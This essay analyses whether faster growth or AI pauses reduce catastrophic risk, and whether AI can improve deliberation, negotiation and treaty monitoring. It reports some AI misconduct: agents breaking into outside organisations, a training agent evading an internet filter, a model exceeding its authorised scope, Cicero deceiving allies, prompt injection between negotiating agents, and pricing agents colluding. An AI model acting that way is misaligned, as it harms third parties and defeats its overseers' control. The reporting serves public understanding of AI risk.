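In the 2024 simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' worth of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The planner also has to restrict consumption heavily. With the simulation's values, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but in the long run the planner lets it grow by only 0.8%, so the share of possible consumption that people enjoy would fall by about 70% every century.

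### What would reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth makes eventual catastrophe certain. Suppose that, however fast technology grows, protection reduces the hazard by a factor of (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup> after *t* years. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

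This example closely resembles the worry about lopsided progress, in which institutions improve at a pace unaffected by technology. The optimistic result requires the opposite assumption, that growth itself produces stricter policy. The model can't show that social competence will keep up, because it assumes a planner who responds as soon as a response is worthwhile.

Step hazard can also reverse the result. Suppose it is proportional to *v*<sup>*ζ*</sup>. If *ζ* = 1, each new technology carries the same risk at any speed. If *ζ* = 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each one, perhaps because researchers run more of their dangerous experiments at once and have less time to learn from each. A passage of the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, says that some finite speed may then be safest, and that this speed stays above zero as long as there is any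 state hazard.

If the best growth rate is above zero, permanent stagnation is ruled out, but hardly anyone in the AI debate proposes that, and growth could still be too fast. Nor does a best rate above zero show that a short pause would add much risk. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and two years of work could reduce it to 9%, the delay would remove about five times as much risk as it added.

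The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together, but faster AI research would probably speed up software long before vaccines. The benefits of wealth also take generations to arrive. In the discussion of leopold's post, one defender of the model conceded that these benefits might never arrive if AI brings the decisive danger within 50 to 100 years.

### Rivalry rather than poverty

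Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, made a more basic objection to Aschenbrenner's early draft. A 2020 comment on the forum quotes his objection. The draft treated safety policy as one decision by the whole world about how much consumption to give up. Shulman called this "assuming away approximately all of the problem", because a world that decided that way would spend nothing on nuclear weapons. It would also have prepared after SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2002–2004, and stopped COVID-19 early.

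Shulman blames externalities and conflict. Even the largest country contains only a small share of the people a global catastrophe would harm, so it has too little reason to pay to prevent one. A government that fears conquest will also spend on dangerous weapons, however rich its citizens are. This objection still applies to the newer versions of the model, because they have a single planner who may care little about the future but has no rival. The 2024 version of the paper does say that "sufficiently extreme policy failures" could make acceleration dangerous, but Shulman considers such failures normal.

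The Manhattan Project illustrates his point. Fear that Nazi Germany was building a bomb helped persuade the United States to accept the risks. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans still tested their bomb in July.

Some evidence supports the wealth effect. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists signs that rich countries have been moving towards safety for decades. Health takes a growing share of spending and research, the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and so has research on alternative energy. These are correlations, and most of the measures protect the people who pay for them, so they provide little evidence about dangers whose victims live mostly abroad.

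Wealth can help with some of those dangers too. In the earlier example of 25 countries that all use a harmful chemical, banning it cost a country 10 and brought that country only 4 in benefits. If people became rich enough to value the same protection three times as much, and the cost stayed the same, a country would gain 12 and ban the chemical without waiting for the others. A weapons race is harder to escape this way, because a richer country has more to lose from defeat as well as from catastrophe, and a richer rival can afford more weapons.

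*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis by Currie (2026), finds a middle case: if racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually stop racing, but often later than would be best for everyone. The result is theoretical, so it shows only that the two effects can coexist.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a benevolent planner would do about AI capable of automating all human work. Even if the chance of extinction were low, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce it, and might not build the AI at all if some risk remained. The main exception is when people's wellbeing can grow without limit, because enormous wealth could then outweigh the risk. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. If so, governments and companies are not acting as the planner would, although the case for faster progress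 assumes that they are.

### Delay as time to learn

Gan's model of an AI pause includes a reason why time itself might help. He writes the monthly hazard of catastrophe as

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*] e<sup>−*S*</sup>,

where *F* is the capability of AI and *Ḟ* is the speed at which it rises. The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning what researchers know about controlling and testing AI systems. It reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger at every later level of capability.

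If AI progress slows, people spend more months at each level of capability but reach it knowing more. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies later hazards by 0.36. Without a slowdown, AI in this scenario goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

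Gan assumed the benefit of delay in this scenario. He took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, along with its judgment that careful regulation would reduce the chance to about 40%. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. His second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), says that nobody has measured this productivity.

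The second paper asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the danger to about 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, even if a company put all its computing power into safety research. The regulator has 30 months in total, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

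One policy that can work is to do only safety research at first and then develop AI at the original speed. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original development with an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves more for safety. A version of this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even with the lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

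The best time to pause is uncertain for the same reason. Weak models add little risk for each year spent waiting, which favors pausing early, but safety researchers may learn more when they have better models to study.

In Gan's first model, some domestic rules that make the leading country safer raise the risk for the world if a rival country keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk has this effect because it slows the leader mostly late in the race, when the rival can catch up and build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. Rules that reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly over time.

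### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows what determines whether delay helps. The numbers are illustrative, and *S* now stands for protective competence in general, including inspections and emergency planning as well as technical knowledge. Technology moves from level 0 to level 1 at speed *v*, so the journey takes 1/*v* years. State hazard is *h* per year and step hazard is *k* for the whole journey. Competence grows by *r* a year, so after *t* years it has multiplied the danger by e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Adding up the hazard gives

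*H* = (*h* + *kv*)(1 − e<sup>−*r*/*v*</sup>) / *r*.

With no growth in competence, this becomes *H* = *h*/*v* + *k*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Step hazard is 0.5 in every row below, and the last two columns compare a one-year journey with a four-year one:

| Case | *h* | *r* | *H* at *v* = 1 | *H* at *v* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence grows, low standing danger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
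| No growth in competence | 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Competence grows, high standing danger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

In the first case, slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe from 38% to 32%. In the second, it raises the chance from 45% to 59%, because people spend three extra years in danger and learn nothing. In the third, they learn as quickly as in the first, but the standing danger is so high that the extra years add more risk than the learning removes.

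Delay therefore helps only if competence grows in the meantime and the standing danger is low. If competence grows as in the first case, slowing technical progress to a quarter of its speed reduces the risk only when *h* is below about 0.19. If *h* is 0.1, competence has to reduce the danger by at least 27% a year for the slowdown to help.

The calculation also assumes that competence grows with time. If it grew with technology instead, and reached the same final level at either speed, slowing down in the first case would raise *H* from 0.47 to 0.71. Gan's model differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mainly in whether competence grows with time or with technology. Better instruments, computers and AI models help people protect themselves, but many things that keep the peace, such as a record of kept promises or a trained inspectorate, take years to build at any level of technology.

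In the forum discussion, one participant cited an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that slower growth favours safety, because extra people and computers help build unsafe AI more than safe AI. Another replied that safety depends on the resources people actually spend on it, since a poor and reckless society could waste any amount of extra time.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

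Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, whatever happens to the overall pace. In the first case of the worked example, doubling the growth of competence while keeping technology at full speed reduces *H* from 0.47 to 0.38. This reduces *H* slightly more than slowing technology to a quarter of full speed does, and society gets the technology three years earlier.

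Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this idea. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of research as a whole.

Clancy shows why the order in which weapons and defences are developed matters. Suppose a charity makes scientific institutions more effective, and as a result biologists discover how to engineer deadly viruses some years earlier. AI companies, which the charity did not affect, might have developed a defence before the discovery would otherwise have happened. In that case, the charity's work lets attackers have the weapon before a defence exists, and people die who would otherwise have lived.

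Clancy also asks whether faster science is good overall. The benefits to health and income outweigh the harm if the new dangers cannot end civilisation and raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. Forecasts for such dangers fall well below this limit, so the answer depends on the chance of extinction, about which forecasters disagree. In a tournament with 170 participants, the yearly extinction risk implied by specialists' forecasts was about 140 times higher than the one implied by forecasts from generalists with good records. With the specialists' figures, one version of his model implies that science should not be sped up if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare, and with the generalists' figures that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the generalists' forecasts.

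Choosing the order in which technologies are developed avoids some of this uncertainty, but people have to know which technologies are protective. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He observed that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to change what defenders can do.

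Modern research supports von Neumann's worry. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but in doing so they also described how to make the virus more dangerous. In AI, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make systems follow people's intentions. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition between companies. The technique made individual models better behaved, but it may also have shortened the time available for other safety work.

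Some cases are easier to judge. Better ventilation, for example, helps against many airborne diseases and gives an attacker very little. Governments could support such work and restrict a short list of clearly dangerous methods without classifying everything in between. Rivals can still disagree about even the clearest cases, because a missile shield that protects one country may threaten another's ability to strike back.

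### The pauses of 2026

AI companies tried slowing down in 2026, but only briefly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations, halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

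OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

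Between these two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises it, Amodei argues that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers an extra year or two to align AI systems, understand what happens inside them, and test them. He also thinks that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

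Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His argument is reasonable for risks that a company bears itself, but the July attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its agents.

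President Trump opposed any slowdown. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, although he signed the voluntary White House accord that month. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, speed is safe largely because richer societies regulate more strictly, so the model gives little support to moving fast with few rules.

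Competition limits even the companies that favour pacing. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Shulman would expect a company to behave this way however rich it became. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

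### What companies did with the time

The pauses were far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. At the productivity Gan assumes, two weeks of safety research at the usual rate would reduce later danger by about 4%. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety research, the reduction would be about 10%. Pauses this short are more useful for repairing a particular fault, such as a leaky test environment, than for building general knowledge.

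OpenAI's fixes have had mixed results. The company strengthened its controls over the summer, but another agent got past a restriction in September. OpenAI caught that agent and stopped the run, so its monitoring worked at least once. Outsiders can't know how many other escapes the new controls prevented.

There is better evidence that effort shifted towards safety, since OpenAI's researchers spent more time on it, especially after the break-in. But a pause also frees computing power, which companies can use in very different ways. The AI Futures Project's options include a pause in which all the computers serve customers. Gan also considers one in which the computers freed from capability research do safety research. To enforce that version, a regulator would have to check what the freed computers were doing, which a count of staff hours can't show.

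## Whether AI can raise social competence

Extra time helps only if people use it to become more competent, and AI might help them do that. It can summarise arguments, draft compromises and search satellite images far faster than people. How much this improves cooperation depends on why people disagree and on whether anyone has to act on their agreements.

In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that researchers had not explored such uses of AI in depth. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of 2024 and found that 64% of the studies on social cohesion were conceptual and 51% predicted mainly harm. Most of the large experiments so far concern group discussion.

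### Finding common ground

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should fall to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. Software combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, as in a ranked-choice election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

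Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This is a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Groups also disagreed less after discussions with the AI, but not after discussions without a mediator. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. Whoever controls how the software combines the rankings has real power, because they can change this balance.

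The participants agreed on a text without having to give anything up. Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together.

Other experiments put a large language model (LLM) into a live group chat as a facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them to find the best one. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5, which had not been told the right answer,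 followed the chat and sometimes summarised it, encouraged a quiet member or argued for an alternative.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI help (33%) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (57%). Part of this gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with AI help were much more likely to be unanimous. When GPT-5 wrote to each member privately, groups revealed hardly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without help (1.9 on average, compared with 1.7). Yet they chose correctly just as often as groups in which GPT-5 wrote to the whole group.

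Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators for comparison, but an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), included them. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator, while human facilitators made no significant difference.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitation on a problem with no correct answer. In groups of three, 879 people discussed for five minutes how to divide money among charities, and their choices determined where $7,200 of real donations went. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred it, mainly because they found it inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

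The AI also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the same conditions. Their approval is therefore a poor safeguard against manipulation. Five minutes is a short time to change anyone's priorities, so longer discussions might have gone better. But the contrast with the hiring task makes sense, because a group can find the best candidate by pooling facts but can't settle that way whether to care more about refugees or forests.

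### From statements to decisions

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. One of the project's two scoring methods rated a statement by its support in the group that liked it least:

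score(*s*) = min over groups *G* of *a*(*s*, *G*),

where *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. A statement with 95% support on one side and 40% on the other scores 40%, so it ranks below one with 70% and 65%. A language model turned the best statements into clearer ones, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. The final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on each side.

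These people already worked for peace and were not negotiating for their governments. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research. Without a comparison group, it can't show how much the AI contributed.

The clearest link to a public decision comes from Warren County, Kentucky. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents, about one in twenty, posted some 4,000 ideas for the county's future and cast more than a million votes on them, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). A Google tool sorted the results into topics. Over about a year, groups of volunteers combined these with their own ideas into nine priorities, which the county's governing body received on 30 April 2026. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the resulting document as the basis for a new comprehensive plan. Kentucky law normally requires zoning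 changes to agree with such a plan, so the exercise may eventually affect what people can build.

However, volunteers and officials decided what to include, and priorities such as developing the riverfront settle few arguments between neighbours. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national follow-up as a focus group of about 2,500 people, recruited from every congressional district.

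More people could take part in deliberation if AI did the summarising, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster without reducing the reading and writing that participants do. Using AI may also keep some people away, which would leave their views out of any common ground it finds. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

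The reform of American kidney allocation illustrates the potential value of faster deliberation. After public consultation, the authorities adopted a formula that doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years, according to Tessler and colleagues. AI could have shortened the drafting and summarising, but the authorities would still have had to adopt the result. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

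### Negotiation

Negotiators often have a reason to hide information that would help them reach a deal. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 for something that a buyer values at 60. If each told a neutral AI system their true limit in confidence, it could propose a price of 50. But if the system always chooses the midpoint, the seller can claim a limit of 55 and get 57.5. If the buyer also lies and claims a limit of 45, the system will find no price that fits both claims, and they will miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

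The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee that a buyer and seller make every worthwhile deal when both sides' limits are private, a deal might not be worthwhile, participation is voluntary and no outsider subsidizes the deal. More intelligent software can't get around this result under those conditions, but it could change the conditions, for example by inspecting each side's confidential records and telling the other only whether a claim was true. Both sides would then have to trust whoever built the software.

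The best-known trial of an AI negotiator tested Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances in private conversations. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Researchers who later studied its messages found that it had misled its allies and broken agreements.

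In 2025, researchers at MIT reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did well on most measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some participants used prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains instructions meant to take control of the other.

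Neither trial produced an agreement that participants then had to keep. An AI mediator may be able to find a settlement that two countries both prefer to war, but if one of them is growing stronger, it will still have a reason to break the settlement later.

### Forecasts and advice for governments

AI could also warn governments of trouble early enough for them to act. A language model can read the news, look up how often similar events have happened, and estimate a probability. In an experiment first published in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts with an AI assistant. Those with a stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. Accuracy improved even when the researchers had told the stronger model to be overconfident and ignore base rates, so the benefit may come partly from having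 any sensible starting number.

As of October 2025, the best model on an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute was still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its average squared error was 0.101, and theirs was 0.081. Newer models may have closed the gap.

Governments have started by using AI for simpler work. In 2025, a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and its results closely matched those of officials. This saves time, but officials still have to decide what to do about the responses.

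A forecast is more likely to lead to action if people have agreed in advance what they will do. The United Nations had arranged to release money for Bangladesh when flood forecasts passed a set level, and in 2020 it paid out about $5 million before the water peaked. Liu's proposal for automatic reviews of workplaces that introduce robots uses the same idea. Agreeing on what should trigger action is the political part, and it is easier for floods, which nobody wants, than for arms programmes.

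Better forecasts can also make conflict more likely. A government with a reliable forecast that its chance of winning a war will drop next year has a reason to attack now, when it might have waited if it were unsure whether it was falling behind.

### Checking compliance

AI can search huge numbers of images, which helps in monitoring agreements that rivals don't trust each other to keep. In 2024, researchers led by Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, published a map of ships that AI had found in satellite images from 2017 to 2021. About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many of them broke no rule, because countries differ in which ships must broadcast their position. Inspectors can use the map to decide where to look, but a government still has to send a patrol boat.

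AI could also help monitor military sites. In a 2017 study, University of Missouri researchers used AI to help people search about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China for missile sites. The search took 42 minutes instead of 60 hours, with about the same accuracy. Cheaper monitoring could be important because, in Gan's model, it allows a pause in AI development to last longer.

A tool that finds missile launchers for an arms inspector can also find them for an enemy planning a first strike. The risk depends on who sees the results and how precise they are. An inspectorate could report only the number of launchers, if both governments trusted it to keep the locations secret.

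AI training is harder to see from space. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that specialised chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. They would also need to know where the chips were, or a country could train a secret model on undeclared chips.

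### Rules and rewards for AI agents

If people use AI agents to negotiate and monitor for them, the agents will have to cooperate too. In the experiment where agents lost nothing by helping, Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. One was an explicit protocol, which spelled out the best policy in the agents' instructions. Another was a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece of information an agent sent. The table gives the results of the protocol and the bonus as percentages of the optimum, calculated from the reported gains:

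| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols roughly double the performance of models that lack competence, while bonuses help those that withhold information. o3 fits this pattern, since it withheld information and gained most from the bonus. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit less well. The researchers had classed GPT-5-mini among the models that withheld information, but the protocol doubled its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but did its own tasks badly, and the protocol raised its output by only a fifth. A developer would probably have to test each model to find out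 what helps it.

The third remedy hid other agents' earnings, some public messages, and the agent's own earlier notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output and reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

All of these agents worked for one imaginary company, so the researchers could write the rules and pay the bonuses, but two rival governments have no authority above them that could do the same.

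### Whether better cooperation does good

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence usually leave people better off, and they give two theoretical arguments and one historical one. The first is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that they expect will often be smaller than the benefits. The second is that gains in coercive competence tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train and remain evenly matched, whereas cooperative skills reinforce each other. The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better over time than smaller, more parasitic ones, in the progression from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

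The harm cooperation does as a side effect can outweigh its benefits. If five firms each gain 1 million by fixing prices and their customers lose 7 million, cooperation has left people worse off overall. AI may make price-fixing easier. In a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, pricing agents based on language models soon kept prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The hypothesis requires the gains to be widely shared, and customers with good AI agents might organise too, but the firms would probably organise first because each has much more at stake than any one customer. Dafoe and colleagues also mention that greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals.

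The claim that coercive gains cancel out depends on both sides gaining equally and at the same time. Suppose each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined strength. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance, and if both double their strength, nothing changes. If one doubles first, the other's chance falls to 33%, a drop of 17 points. In the earlier bargaining example, a drop of about 6 points was enough to start a war. Even if the other side catches up a year later, a war may already have started.

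Many victims of coercion are also not competitors in any contest. If two gangs both get better at extortion, shopkeepers pay more to each. If governments everywhere get better at watching dissidents, those gains don't cancel out for the dissidents.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive weapons, they rely on deterrence and note that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction so far. That record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Deterrence reduces how often people use destructive capabilities, but mutual gains in those capabilities still increase the damage if deterrence fails.

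The historical argument has a similar weakness. Larger states often grew by conquering smaller ones, as the importance of cavalry in the Seshat data suggests. Their success doesn't show that the people living in them were better off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say rivalry between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperation within them, so the skills of cooperating and competing may be hard to develop separately.

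One suggestion is to look for abilities that favour cooperation. A candidate is the ability to make contracts that bind every party, rather than threats that one party makes alone. Another is hardware that can prove what it has observed, since it helps honest parties more than liars. Neither is completely safe. Members of a cartel, for example, could also sign a binding contract. But these tools at least give people a choice of what to build first.

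### Building the tools early

Forethought, the research organisation that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, wants people to make that choice deliberately. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that people can bring forward particular uses of AI even if they can't do much about its overall pace. For example, they could collect the data a tool needs, build software around existing models, and prepare users before the models are good enough. When AI is advancing quickly, getting a tool a few months earlier could matter a lot. In 2026, Forethought published sketches of possible coordination tools, including automated negotiation and confidential monitoring.

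The case is strongest for tools that companies have little reason to build. Many firms will pay for an agent that bargains well for them, but hardly anyone will buy software for checking compliance with arms treaties unless governments ask for it.

Building software early may not help much if governments are slow to adopt it. Suppose models good enough to monitor a treaty arrive in two years, building the product takes another year, and governments then need three years to approve it, so they can first use it in year six. If the product were built before the models arrived, governments could use it in year five. If they also approved it before then, they could use it in year two. Approving an unfinished product is difficult, but officials could agree on tests for it and practise with weaker versions.

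The available figures suggest that governments are adopting AI quickly from a low base. In a 2024 survey of 87 government bodies by Britain's National Audit Office, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI (which produces text or images) rose from 32 to 282. Both sets of figures predate the current models.

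In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving 26 minutes a day on average. One department that evaluated its own trial found no clear evidence of higher productivity. Saving time on tasks such as emails also doesn't show whether AI helps governments make better decisions or agree on inspections with a rival.

Rich governments and large companies can afford the best models and have the staff to use them. A poor country has fewer experienced diplomats, so it might gain more from a good AI negotiator than a rich country would, but only if their systems are comparable. Otherwise, AI could worsen the terms the poor country has to accept. A donor could pay for access, or an international body could offer both sides the same AI mediator, though a government with a better private system might decline to use it.

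Even if every government had the same AI tools, the tools would help most where missing information is the main obstacle. A reliable way to detect underground nuclear tests from abroad might have made a wider test ban possible in 1963, but accurate inspections did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003.
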